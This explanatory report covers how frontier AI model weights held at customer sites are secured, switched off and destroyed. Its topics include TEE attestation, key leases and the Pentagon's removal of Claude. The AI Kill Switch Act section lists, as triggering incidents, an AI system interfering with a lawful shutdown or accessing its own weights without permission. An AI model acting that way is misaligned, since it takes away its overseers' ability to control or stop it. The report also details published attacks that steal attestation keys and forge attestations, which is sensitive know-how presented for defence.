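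The rule's strength also depends on how independent the two people are. In the group of ten, the chance that at least two are separately willing to steal in the same year is about 1 in 22,000. The real risk is much higher, because one dishonest person can recruit or deceive a colleague. If a thief manages this one time in ten, the risk rises to about 1 in 1,000. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a small favour. Such favours are less likely if the second person works for a different employer, such as the developer.

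Safeguards against misuse by staff are likely to be weakest in the emergency the customer wanted the copy for. If the developer becomes insolvent, there may be nobody there reading the logs or answering approval requests, while employees about to lose their jobs still have access. A government order like the one in June 2026 could exclude half the people who normally check one another. The custodian should name and train substitutes beforehand, or someone may suspend the two-person rule to keep the model running.

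## Keeping weights encrypted on hardware that someone else holds

Confidential computing is meant to stop a custodian's staff from reading the weights, and so from selling them. It decrypts the weights only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected part of a processor whose memory even the machine's own operating system cannot read. This is good at stopping a remote intruder or an administrator who has only software access. It is much weaker against someone who can open the server, and that is the person a developer has to worry about when the server is in a customer's building.

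The weights normally have to be readable somewhere, because a processor needs the actual numbers to calculate an answer. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on encrypted numbers, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) rules it out for now as too immature for the scale and speed of AI inference.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The same paper contains a reference design for confidential inference. Anthropic wrote it with Pattern Labs, a security company since renamed Irregular. The design works in this order:

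1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends the file to the site. The site can keep it on ordinary storage, because the file is useless without the key.
2. The server starts, and its hardware measures each piece of software before running it. A measurement is a hash, like the one an escrow agent uses to check a deposit.
3. The hardware lists the measurements in a document and signs it. This signed evidence is an attestation. It includes a temporary public key that the program inside the TEE has just created.
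4. A key service, which may be in another country, checks the signature and compares the measurements with those of approved software.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it back. The site's own computers relay the message, but only the program in the TEE can open it.
6. That program decrypts the weights inside the protected memory of the server's main processor (the CPU) and its accelerators, and starts answering requests.

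In the second step, the hardware has to detect a change anywhere in a long chain of software, using only a small register. It does this by folding each new measurement into the previous result. If cₖ is the k-th piece of software to start and H is the hash function, the register changes from rₖ₋₁ to

rₖ = H(rₖ₋₁ ‖ H(cₖ)),

where ‖ means writing one number after the other. A change to one early component alters every later value. Malicious software that starts later can add to the chain, but it cannot return the register to the value that the key service expects.

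An attestation identifies the software but doesn't show that it is safe. The program in the TEE can read all the weights and send answers out, so a bug or a few malicious lines could make it send out weights too, and the attestation would still be valid. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the program's source code. Whoever compiles that code could still add something to the program. A reproducible build lets each party detect this by compiling the same source on its own machines and checking that the results are identical to the last bit.

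The key service also has to stop releasing keys to any version of the program in which engineers find a flaw, because a thief could run that version deliberately. It must also refuse any machine in debugging mode, which lets an engineer watch the program's memory. The design protects the weights only while the model is answering requests, so a thief could still steal them from an unencrypted backup in the developer's office.

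### Who has to trust whom

With confidential computing, a developer doesn't have to trust a site's staff as much, but everyone has to put more trust in chip makers and in whoever runs the key service.

| Party | What the design protects it from | What it must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The operator or customer reading the weights | The chips and their signing keys, the key service, the program in the TEE, physical security at the site |
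| Customer | The operator or developer reading its requests, if they stay encrypted all the way to the TEE | The same chips and program, and the willingness of the operator and the key service to keep the model running |
| Operator | Having to handle secrets in readable form | That a program it cannot look into won't attack its other systems |

This arrangement gives the customer privacy but does not guarantee uninterrupted service. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* acknowledges that the operator of the machines can still refuse to start a program or can shut it down.

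The security of the key depends heavily on where the key service runs. The most convenient choice is the cloud company's own service, which may already be able to check attestations. But then only an access rule keeps the key from everyone outside the TEE. A thief who took over the developer's administrator account could change the rule, and the cloud company could bypass it. The developer can avoid these risks by running the service on its own machine, but that machine is difficult to build securely and needs a connection to the site.

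The remaining option is to run the key service inside the TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this. It is also the most awkward option for continuity, because some TEEs have no permanent storage and a power cut erases a key held only in protected memory. A bank that needed such a copy to survive 90 days would want backup power and a second machine holding the key.

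If the decryption key comes from a service located elsewhere, the server must connect to that service every time it restarts, and more often if the key expires. For particularly risky models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline until a server has to load the weights. That gives a thief fewer opportunities, but if the server crashes at night, the organization hosting it may have to wait until someone at the developer is available to bring the key service online.

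### Protecting the accelerator

Accelerators do most of the computation and are separate devices from the CPU, so a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU is not enough to protect the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe two designs that also cover the accelerators.

In one design, the manufacturer builds the protection into the accelerator. The accelerator receives the encrypted weights, decrypts them itself, disables its debugging functions while it works, and signs its own attestation. The decryption key can go straight to the accelerator, so the CPU only passes on data it cannot read. Alternatively, a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the CPU can decrypt the weights and re-encrypt them for the accelerator, but then both devices need protection.

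The other design suits accelerators without such functions. Either the hardware allows only the CPU's TEE to reach the accelerator, or the designers treat an entire virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others) as the TEE and attach the accelerator to it. According to the paper, this connection is not fully secure, because the weights travel unencrypted from the CPU to the accelerator. Using a whole virtual machine also puts an operating system inside the protected area, which adds code that might contain a flaw.

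Built-in protection is clearly better if someone hostile can open the server, because a device attached to the internal connection would pick up only encrypted data. Otherwise, the choice between these designs matters fairly little.

NVIDIA offers a reference architecture that combines built-in protection with a CPU TEE. It wraps each program in a small virtual machine so that customers don't have to rewrite their applications. An agent inside that machine collects evidence from the CPU and the accelerators and sends it to a key broker. The broker has another service compare the evidence with known good values, and that service may query NVIDIA's or Intel's online verification service about the hardware. The broker releases the key only after this check. An isolated site would need local substitutes for all of these services before it could restart the model.

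The architecture is a blueprint that companies such as Dell, HPE and Red Hat help turn into products. Products that follow it could still differ in who runs the key broker or how quickly they reject outdated software. NVIDIA also says the architecture does not cover flaws in the application itself, or network connections and storage outside the protected hardware.

AWS takes another approach with Nitro, its own hardware and software for running virtual machines. Separate cards handle storage and networking, and the main processor runs only a minimal hypervisor, the program that divides a server into virtual machines. *Overview of the AWS Nitro System* (Wilson, 2026) promises "zero operator access" on every Nitro server, and AWS extends that promise to data that customers send to an accelerator. AWS has published too little about the connection to the accelerators to classify Nitro with confidence,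 but it resembles the bridged design in protecting a whole virtual machine.

| Design | How weights reach the accelerator | Who vouches for the machine | Main weakness against someone on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in protection | Encrypted | The accelerator's maker, and the CPU's maker if both have TEEs | Flaws in the accelerator, or in the CPU's TEE if there is one |
| CPU enclave with a bridge | Unencrypted, over a restricted connection | The CPU's maker or the cloud company | A device on the internal connection |
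| NVIDIA's reference architecture | Encrypted | NVIDIA and the CPU's maker | Tampering with the CPU's memory |
| AWS Nitro | Undisclosed | AWS | Hard to judge from public documents |

The newest version, Nitro v7, went on sale on 1 December 2026, and its publicly described improvements are mostly in speed. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that it carries up to 1.6 terabits a second, four times as much as v6, and relays only a general promise of "outstanding security". Dotson (2026), in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*, presents the lack of operator access as a feature of Nitro in general, and Wilson dates that feature to the first version in 2017. Amazon has named v7 as one reason Anthropic let Claude run in customers' buildings, so v7 may contain protections that AWS has shown only to Anthropic. Other developers and customers cannot count those protections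 when they assess Nitro's security.

### Which claims outsiders have checked

Most of the claims so far come from companies describing their own products. *Confidential Inference Systems*, by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is a partial exception. Anthropic doesn't make the chips and would lose its weights if they failed, although Pattern Labs has an interest in selling security work to developers. The paper also describes a design and doesn't test a finished system.

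The main outside check on Nitro is an architecture review that AWS commissioned from the security firm NCC Group. By Wilson's account, the review affirmed all of AWS's security claims, but NCC Group published it in 2023, more than three years before v7 went on sale. The review is useful evidence that AWS's administrators have no hidden way in, but weak evidence that Nitro can keep out a hostile technician on a customer's premises.

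AWS has since added the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component that keeps virtual machines on the same server apart. It comes with 330,000 lines of mathematical proof that it does this correctly. A computer checks every step, so the proof is worth more than an ordinary assurance, and any mistake is likely to be in the assumptions or in the definition of what AWS set out to prove. AWS wrote both, and outsiders have yet to examine them, though AWS plans to let third parties inspect the source code and the proofs. AWS supplies the engine with the sixth generation of Nitro on servers that use Amazon's Graviton5 processor, so a buyer should ask whether the accelerator servers in its own building have it too. The proof covers only software, so it does not rule out tampering with the hardware.

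The most impartial evidence comes from researchers who try to break these products, and much of it is unfavourable. They mainly target Intel's SGX, a TEE for single programs, and Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, which are TEEs for whole virtual machines. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk includes CacheWarp, which in 2023 became the first software attack to defeat SEV-SNP's protection against altered data. Two attacks on TDX followed in 2024, as did HyperTheft, which recovered model weights by observing how encrypted data changed. In February 2025 Google reported a flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, the processor's lowest-level instructions, onto AMD chips.

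Manufacturers can often repair such flaws with an update. The developer is then safe if its key service withholds keys from machines that have not installed it, although this could cut off a customer who is slow to update. Researchers can buy an Intel or AMD server second-hand and take it apart, but AWS does not sell Nitro servers separately, so Nitro's shorter record of published attacks is less reassuring than it looks.

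### The cost in speed

*CloakLM* cites two earlier studies to estimate that protection adds about 10 to 20% to inference delay. One of them, by Chrapek and colleagues in 2025, found that an NVIDIA H100 produced 4 to 8% fewer tokens with protection on. The loss shrank as the accelerator handled more and longer requests at once. The loss is fairly small because the weights move into the accelerator only when the model loads. After that, the machine has to encrypt only the requests, the answers and some instructions.

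The H100 dates from 2022. By its own figures, NVIDIA advertises almost no performance loss from encryption on the next generation, Blackwell. No independent measurement appears to be public for the Rubin generation, which AWS began offering in December 2026, or for Claude on Nitro v7. Buyers therefore have to compare performance with and without encryption on their own requests.

For the imaginary bank, the difference between those estimates could decide whether it has to buy another server. Its essential work peaks at about 1,050 tokens a second, and two servers produce 1,200. If it ran a proprietary model of similar speed inside TEEs, a loss of 8% would leave 1,104 tokens a second, which is enough. A loss of 20% would leave 960, so the bank would have to use its spare server and buy another spare.

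Large installations are also harder to protect. *CloakLM* points out that if a model runs across several servers, one server without the right hardware breaks the protection for all of them. NVIDIA's technology can protect at most a single rack of 72 accelerators as a whole, and it does not protect connections between racks. A copy that serves one bank fits easily within that limit, but a national service for millions of users might not.

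### When the possible attacker owns the building

In a public cloud, customers have no physical access to the machines, and the operator would lose much of its business if its staff stole from a developer. On the customer's own premises, the people the developer wants to exclude may choose the guards, control the cameras and spend days alone with the server. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that someone with this access could carry out by attaching a small device to the server's memory, which may be the older DDR4 type or the newer DDR5.

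| Attack | Memory | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | DDR4 | About $50 | Readable data from Intel's SGX, and undetected changes to virtual machines under AMD's SEV-SNP |
| WireTap | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | The key that SGX uses to sign attestations |
| TEE.fail | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines, and a signing key from a virtual machine under SEV-SNP |

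TEE.fail matters most for new installations because, as SecurityWeek notes, the other two attacks worked only on DDR4 memory. Besides physical access, it requires control of the kernel, the core of the operating system, and takes about three minutes, according to a report quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). A burglar would struggle to get both kinds of access, but a custodian's own system administrator might already have them.

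In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built the equipment for such attacks surprisingly cheaply, from second-hand parts and with tools that a hobbyist would own. They note that earlier work had put the cost at around $170,000. They trace the weakness to a compromise in the design of server chips. These chips always encrypt the same data in the same place to the same result, so an observer can recognise repetitions. An earlier version of SGX for personal computers avoided this but could protect only 512 megabytes. Manufacturers gave up the stronger method to protect as much as a terabyte, which is roughly what a large model needs.

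The researchers took no frontier weights, but an attestation key may be more useful to a thief than a brief look at a machine's memory. With a stolen key, they could make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. They also presented an attestation from a different computer's NVIDIA accelerator as their own, and ran AI software with no TEE at all while passing NVIDIA's check. A key service deceived this way would send the weights' decryption key to a machine where anyone could read them. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that some of the stolen keys came from fully updated machines in trusted status, so checking that a machine's software was up to date would not have exposed the deception.

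An attacker can also use a stolen attestation key far from the server it came from. If a developer's key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, a key stolen from the least guarded one anywhere in the world could put the weights at risk.

Intel and AMD published advisories but replied that their products are not meant to resist attacks requiring physical access, SecurityWeek reports. They had said so in their technical documents for years. The fault lies more with how others describe the technology. Wombatech (2025) criticised the "exaggerated promises and misconceptions" of companies that build on these chips. NVIDIA, for instance, describes its architecture as protecting proprietary models on infrastructure that customers operate, yet it lists hardware tampering neither as a covered threat nor as an exclusion.

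Intel has indicated that new microcode cannot change the memory encryption of its current processors, so an update won't solve the problem on existing machines. Chuang and colleagues expect attacks of this kind to remain possible for the foreseeable future. They report that some services now check whether a machine is in a secure data centre, or release secrets only to individual processors on an approved list. Both checks work well in a cloud, but on a customer's premises the possible attacker has the approved processor in their own building. The list would still block a forged attestation from a machine elsewhere, but the customer could tamper with the approved machine itself.

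RAND's two highest security levels require a trusted execution environment (TEE) that includes protection against physical attacks. Server processors from Intel and AMD do not meet that condition on their own, whatever software a custodian adds. For an on-premises copy, the developer therefore needs a locked enclosure that the customer cannot unlock, cameras monitored by someone other than the customer, and sensors that make the server erase the weights' encryption key from its memory when someone opens the enclosure. If the customer refuses these measures, the developer should assume that the customer could eventually read the weights.

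A TEE is still worth having on premises, because without one an administrator can copy the weights with a few commands and leave little trace. The TEE means a thief has to open the server and tamper with it, which gives guards a chance to notice.

### Scrambling the weights in memory

According to *CloakLM*, NVIDIA's protection restricts access to the accelerator's memory but leaves the contents unencrypted, because encrypting them would slow every calculation. In the largest accelerators, this memory sits in the same package as the processor, so reaching it probably takes laboratory equipment. The CPU's memory is encrypted but comes on plug-in modules, so it may be the easier target for now.

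*CloakLM* proposes a software defence for the accelerator. Serving software normally stores weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory, in the order the model uses them, and leaves them there while the service runs. Anyone who obtains a raw copy of the memory can use that order to reconstruct the model. CloakLM loads the layers in a random order, scatters their contents across memory in two-megabyte blocks, and can reshuffle the blocks later. While the model runs, CloakLM also fills the connection between the CPU and the accelerator with meaningless traffic to slow down copying.

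The researchers tested this on models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. From an unprotected copy of the memory, they rebuilt 11 gigabytes of a Llama model in about eight hours. With the scrambling, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in that time. The extra traffic increased the time needed to copy 48 gigabytes from about 45 seconds to more than eight minutes. Users would not have noticed a delay in the answers as long as the software reshuffled rarely. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which would add about 18 minutes for a one-terabyte model.

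The conditions of the rebuilding test favoured the defence, because the simulated thief looked for the right order of the blocks only by trying arrangements until the model gave a known answer. Sixty-four megabytes fill 32 blocks, which have about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders. A more capable thief might work out which blocks belong together from patterns in the numbers. The researchers also tested the defence against eavesdropping on the internal connection, but only in simulation and on a small classifier. The defence cut the reconstructed classifier's accuracy from about 90% to 50%, no better than guessing.

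A more serious limitation for outside copies is that *CloakLM* assumes an honest host. The server's software records where each block went, so an administrator who controls that software can reassemble the model. The host may be trustworthy when a developer rents machines and runs its own software on them, but on a customer's premises the host is the main threat. CloakLM could still be useful inside a TEE as a second obstacle for someone who reaches the accelerator's memory, though it would not protect against a forged attestation.

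### A sealed module for weights

The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked confidential computing as the fourth most important priority in AI security. Eighth was a "tamper-proof secure weight module", specialised hardware that would protect weights against theft or misuse. They ranked neither among the six most cost-effective priorities. RAND had called for something similar to the module in 2024, comparing it to the hardware security modules that banks use for the keys behind card payments. The banks' modules perform calculations with a key on request but never reveal it, and the better ones erase the key if someone opens the case.

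A module for weights would accept requests and return answers, and its circuits could limit how much data leaves each day. The manufacturer would design it to withstand an adversary who has physical possession of it, so it would address the physical attacks that Intel and AMD exclude from their threat models. It could also keep the key inside the case from the start, so an attacker could not obtain the key by forging an attestation.

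A weight module would be hard to build. It would have to enclose a terabyte of fast memory and the accelerators that read it, which together draw ten kilowatts or more, whereas a payment module protects a few short keys and can be as small as a book. Pipes or vents for cooling would make the case harder to seal. Technicians could not replace a failed part without triggering the alarm. A knock or a faulty sensor could also trigger it and erase the key when the customer needs the model, so a customer would want two modules or a quick way to get a new key.

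No such module for a frontier model appears to be on sale as of December 2026. Gekker and colleagues estimate that the wider effort to reach SL5 would take more than five years. Anyone deciding in 2027 whether to place a copy outside the developer therefore has to rely on ordinary servers and good physical security.

### A checklist for a supplier's claim

A supplier that advertises "confidential" hosting should be able to answer the questions below in writing. The last column shows how far the public documents on Nitro v7 answer them, as an example of how much a buyer may have to find out privately.

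| Question | A satisfactory answer | Public answer for Nitro v7 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does the protection keep out? | It names remote intruders, the operator's staff, the customer's staff and people who can touch the machine | AWS's own operators; Wilson also mentions physical attacks but gives no details |
| Where are the weights readable? | It covers every memory and every internal connection | AWS encrypts the main processor's memory on recent servers; nothing specific on the path to the accelerator |
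| Who runs the key service? | A named party, with the rules for changing its approvals | Undisclosed for proprietary models |
| Which machines can get the key? | Only individually listed ones with current updates | Undisclosed |
| Who can inspect the software? | The developer and the customer can read it and reproduce the build | AWS plans to open the Isolation Engine to third parties |
| Who has tested the system? | An outside team, on this version, with permission to open the hardware | NCC Group reviewed the architecture of an earlier version |
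| What happens if someone opens the server? | An alarm reaches the developer, and the machine erases the key | Undisclosed |
| Can the model restart without outside services? | Yes, as shown in a rehearsal with the network disconnected | Undisclosed |
| How much speed does the protection cost? | A measurement on the buyer's own requests | No figure for a frontier model |

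## Deciding who can switch a copy off and when it must be destroyed

Whatever hardware protects an outside copy, someone has to supply the key that decrypts the weights. If the developer must approve each decryption, it can stop a thief who has taken the machine, but it can also cut off the customer who paid for the copy. If the customer can decrypt the weights alone, the developer can do neither by withholding the key. No key arrangement fully removes this conflict, because a thief at the customer's machine may look just like the customer. The parties can only agree on how long the model may run without the developer's approval and who else may give it.

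### Four ways to control the key

The developer can insist on approving every start, so that the server must request the key from the developer's key service each time it loads the model. A refusal takes effect only at the next restart, because the weights of a running model are already decrypted in memory. If a server restarts at random about once a month, it has about a 5% chance of running for 90 days without a restart, so the imaginary bank could not rely on it running that long. The developer is not fully protected either, because soldiers who take over a data centre can leave the server running and use the model until something forces a restart.

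A key lease is permission to decrypt that expires unless someone renews it. The program inside the protected hardware keeps the key until the expiry date, then stops answering and erases the key from memory. The developer can refuse to renew, but the customer keeps the model until the current lease ends. (If the developer can also send an immediate stop command, the lease guarantees the customer nothing.)

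The parties can also split the key so that any three of five holders can unlock the model, with or without the developer. This works well for rare events such as a release from escrow, but getting three organisations to approve a renewal every week would be tedious. It makes more sense for the developer to renew the lease alone in normal times and for the other holders to step in only if the developer stops. They would then have until the current lease expires to act.

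With permanent release, the customer receives the key and needs nobody's approval again.

| Arrangement | Who can refuse | How long the model runs after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Approval at every start | Developer | Until the next restart |
| Key lease | Developer | Until the lease expires |
| Shared key | Any three of five holders, if unlocking takes three | Until the next restart, or the end of the lease if there is one |
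| Permanent release | Nobody but the customer | Indefinitely |

The last column applies equally to a customer in a dispute and to a thief who has seized the running machine.

### How long a lease should last

If each lease lasts 30 days and the site renews it every week, a customer whom the developer cuts off keeps the model for 23 to 30 days, depending on how recently the site renewed the lease. In general, a lease of L days renewed every R days leaves between L − R and L days. The 30-day lease would have outlasted the 19-day suspension of Fable 5, provided the customer could lawfully keep running its copy. To be sure of 90 days with weekly renewals, the bank would need a 97-day lease.

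Anyone who seizes the machine gets the same amount of time to use it. At 600 tokens a second, the speed assumed for the bank's servers, one server can produce about 52 million tokens a day.

| Lease | Renewal | Time left after a cut-off | Most output from one seized server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | Daily | 6 to 7 days | 0.4 billion tokens |
| 30 days | Weekly | 23 to 30 days | 1.6 billion |
| 30 days | Daily | 29 to 30 days | 1.6 billion |
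| 91 days | Daily | 90 to 91 days | 4.7 billion |
| 97 days | Weekly | 90 to 97 days | 5.0 billion |
| 120 days | Every 30 days | 90 to 120 days | 6.2 billion |

More frequent renewal gives the customer a longer guaranteed minimum without giving a thief any more time. A connected site should therefore renew daily. An air-gapped site that relies on a monthly courier needs a 120-day lease to guarantee the same 90 days.

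These figures assume that the developer learns of the seizure at once. If thieves leave the machine connected and nobody notices for ten days, the developer will keep renewing the lease, so a 30-day lease could give the thieves up to 40 days of use.

The lease also needs a reliable clock. An administrator who could set the clock back might extend the lease forever, so the time has to come from protected hardware or from signed messages that the administrator cannot alter. The parties could limit output as well as time. The bank's essential work produces 2.7 billion output tokens in 90 days, so its lease could expire after that number or after 97 days, whichever came first. A thief running the server at full speed would then get about half as much output as under a time limit alone. The hardware would have to keep the count when switched off, or the thief could reset it by restarting the machine.

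The contract should state when the developer may refuse to renew the lease, because otherwise the developer could use every renewal as a threat. Evidence of theft, a failed security inspection and a legal order are reasonable grounds, but a disagreement about price is not. During a price dispute, the developer should have to keep renewing until an arbitrator decides. The contract also has to name someone to run the key service if the developer becomes insolvent, since the lease would otherwise expire with nobody to renew it.

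If many customers rely on a single key service, an attacker who disables it or a government that orders it to stop can interrupt every customer's access when their leases run out.

### Why a switch cannot recall a readable copy

A switch works by withholding the decryption key or stopping the program that uses it, so it can't stop someone who has already copied the decrypted weights. At ten gigabits a second, copying one terabyte takes about 13 minutes, so a thief with an unrestricted connection could finish long before the next weekly lease renewal. The thief can then run the weights on other machines with software that doesn't check the lease. If the developer refuses to renew after that, it stops only the lawful customer's copy.

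The developer may still have good reason to switch off the copy at the original site, for example if the thief has taken only part of the file or could come back for the next version. A switch is also useful against a customer who misuses the model, or against a model that misbehaves, as long as nobody has extracted the weights. A developer that relies on a switch must therefore keep the weights sealed in hardware for the whole life of the copy.

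Anthropic told the appeals court that it had no off switch for the Pentagon's Claude. AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026) reports that an Anthropic executive said the company could update a model only with approval from the government and its cloud provider. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, a monitoring program recorded a risk score for each prompt in the government version of Claude, but Anthropic could not see the scores and the program could not block anything. Anthropic's limits on military use were only contractual. For Anthropic, this amounted to permanent release, although a cloud provider still stood between the military and the weights.

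### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down. Representative Ted Lieu introduced the bill as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026, and it does not appear to have advanced by December. The Department of Homeland Security would have 90 days after enactment to write the rules. It would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a model, disabling one capability or moving work to a backup or an earlier version.

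The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". These include interference with a lawful shutdown, unintended AI conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, and an AI system gaining access to its own weights without permission. Theft by people is not on the list, so a burglary at a customer's site would not by itself justify an order. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours but would have to obey in the meantime, and disobedience could cost it up to $20 million a day.

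The bill does not mention copies held by customers. It would cover a company that operates a system developed with more than $100 million of computing power, offers that system to others through an interface or hosted service, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, counting affiliates. The bank would not be covered if it ran a copy only for its own fraud alerts. AWS might be, because it operates models and sells access to them.

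A large developer would probably be a covered entity, but it is unclear whether its duty would extend to copies on a customer's machines. The developer must be able to stop inference of "a covered technology of such covered entity", and a court could read this to include every copy of its model or only the copies it runs itself. On the broad reading, a developer could no longer release a copy that it could not later stop. The Pentagon's copy of Claude would also have failed the requirement, because Anthropic could not stop it. A short key lease might be acceptable for an isolated site, though the model would keep running for days or weeks after the order.

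The department could settle the question without a new law. The bill requires it to update the definitions of covered companies and systems every year and to consider, among other factors, how developers make their weights available. A contract signed now should therefore specify who pays for adding a switch if the law later requires one.

### What happens when the contract ends

Standard terms contain few rules for shutting down or destroying a copy. Section 10 of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, covers software, containers, data and other works that customers install on their own systems. OpenAI can end the licence by written notice, and the customer must then "permanently delete the Licensed Materials and all copies thereof". The section sets no deadline, makes no exception for backups and does not require proof of deletion. It does not mention model weights, although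 "data" is broad enough to include them.

Two other terms would be a problem for a customer that wants continuity. Section 10 lets the customer use the installed materials only with OpenAI's services, so it has no right to keep using them if those services stop. The service terms also override the customer's main agreement wherever the two conflict, so a customer that negotiates a right to keep running a model should have OpenAI agree in writing that this right prevails over section 10. OpenAI wrote these terms for ordinary software, and a contract placing frontier weights with a customer would need far more detailed ones.

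When such a contract ends, the first step is to list every copy. The list should include backups, the drives used for each delivery, and versions that the customer compressed or trained further, since those versions still contain most of what a thief would want. It should also include files that software creates automatically, such as a record of memory saved after a crash.

| Measure | What it achieves | What it can miss |
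|---|---|---|
| Returning the delivery drives | Takes those drives out of the custodian's hands | Copies made from them |
| Deleting files | Ends ordinary access | Backups, and data that stays on a drive until something overwrites it |
| Wiping keys | Makes every encrypted copy unreadable at once, including backups | Readable copies and spare keys |
| Destroying drives | Removes whatever they held | Drives missing from the list |
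| Certificate, logs and a witness | Record who destroyed what, and when | Copies that nobody recorded |

Wiping the keys is the fastest measure, and it works even on a backup in a distant warehouse. The developer should encrypt each customer's copy with a different key, so that destroying one key doesn't affect other customers. In a three-of-five scheme, at least three holders have to destroy their shares, because the remaining two cannot recover the key. The custodian should physically destroy any drive that ever held readable weights. Solid-state drives keep spare areas that ordinary software cannot reach, so overwriting the file may leave parts of it behind. A classified site will normally have to destroy its drives too, since it cannot return them. Only someone with a clearance can witness the destruction there.

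The contract should also require destruction if the custodian changes owner, fails a security inspection or goes bankrupt. Bankruptcy is the hardest case, because creditors may sell the machines before anyone remembers to delete the weights. A lease helps because the key disappears from the machine on the expiry date, even if all the custodian's staff have left.

Sometimes the law will require a copy to be preserved rather than destroyed. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to preserve the model's weights and operating records, and a court may demand the same during a lawsuit. The parties can comply by keeping one encrypted copy that nobody may run and setting a new date for destroying it.

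### Removing Claude from the Pentagon's systems

The Pentagon's removal of Claude shows how long it can take to stop depending on a model. Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February 2026 and allowed six months. The 180-day order of 6 March gave staff until 2 September, but a second memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days, which moved the deadline to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

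Officials had to give priority to systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defence, and contractors had to certify that they had complied, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). Only the department's chief information officer could grant an exemption. She would consider one only for critical work with no viable alternative, and only with a plan to reduce the risk, as CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* reported.

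Passing the order down took much of the time. The Air Force issued its own version on 21 May. On 9 July its research laboratory told contractors to find and report every use of Anthropic's products by 1 August and remove them by 1 September. As Breaking Defense pointed out, a company may not know that a program it bought relies on Claude. Scientific American reported that Pentagon staff had to disconnect Claude from each system separately, and that any replacement needed security approval before it could enter a classified network.

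On 10 September Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models, and that the work on Maven, a Palantir military system, had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as expecting to finish by the end of the month. Michael had led the Pentagon's side of the dispute and had reason to present the move as a success, but later coverage supports him. In early October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools, according to Prensa Libre's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). The process took about seven months.

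A 30-day lease would have been far too short for the military's move away from Claude. If Anthropic had stopped renewing one on the day of the ban, the military would have lost Claude by 29 March. CBS News reported that US forces were using Claude in the war on Iran that month. The department instead required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, and Anthropic's chief executive had repeatedly offered to help with the move. Other customers' contracts should include lease renewals throughout a changeover and help from the supplier.

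Michael's 90% refers to work moved, which is a poor guide to how many weight files remain, because an agency can move all its work to another model while the old weights are still on a drive. Most contractors probably had no weights to delete, only software that sent requests to Claude. For them, removal meant finding and replacing those connections. Whoever ran the classified machines had to destroy the weights themselves.

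An agency may also regret destroying its copy too early. If a court overturned the designation, Anthropic could deliver the weights again, but the agency might have to repeat weeks of inspection and testing.

### What deletion can and cannot prove

A custodian can prove that it destroyed a particular drive by having a witness check the serial number against the list and watch the drive go into a shredder, but there is no similar way to prove that no other copy of the weights exists.

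A signed certificate adds little evidence that a custodian has destroyed its copy. If one custodian in fifty secretly keeps a copy and signs as readily as the honest ones, the chance of a hidden copy is still 2% after the developer receives the certificate. Linwei Ding signed such a statement for Google before the company discovered his earlier uploads. The certificate is still worth having because the developer can sue more easily if it is false.

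A stronger test can show that a single machine no longer holds the weights. The developer fills all its memory and drives with random data, which cannot be compressed, and then asks for a hash of that data combined with a new random number. A machine that still held a terabyte of weights would have no room for a terabyte of the random data, so it could not calculate the right answer. The custodian can cheat by hiding an extra drive or fetching the missing data from another computer, so someone has to inspect the machine and disconnect it before the test. The test cannot rule out copies on other machines.

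The best evidence that the custodian kept no copy is how the weights were handled in the years before deletion. If the weights were readable only inside sealed hardware, and the developer received a log of every decryption and every drive that entered or left, the custodian had few chances to make a secret copy. If administrators could open the file throughout the contract, destroying the drives at the end proves very little. A watermark would help only if the hidden copy were found.
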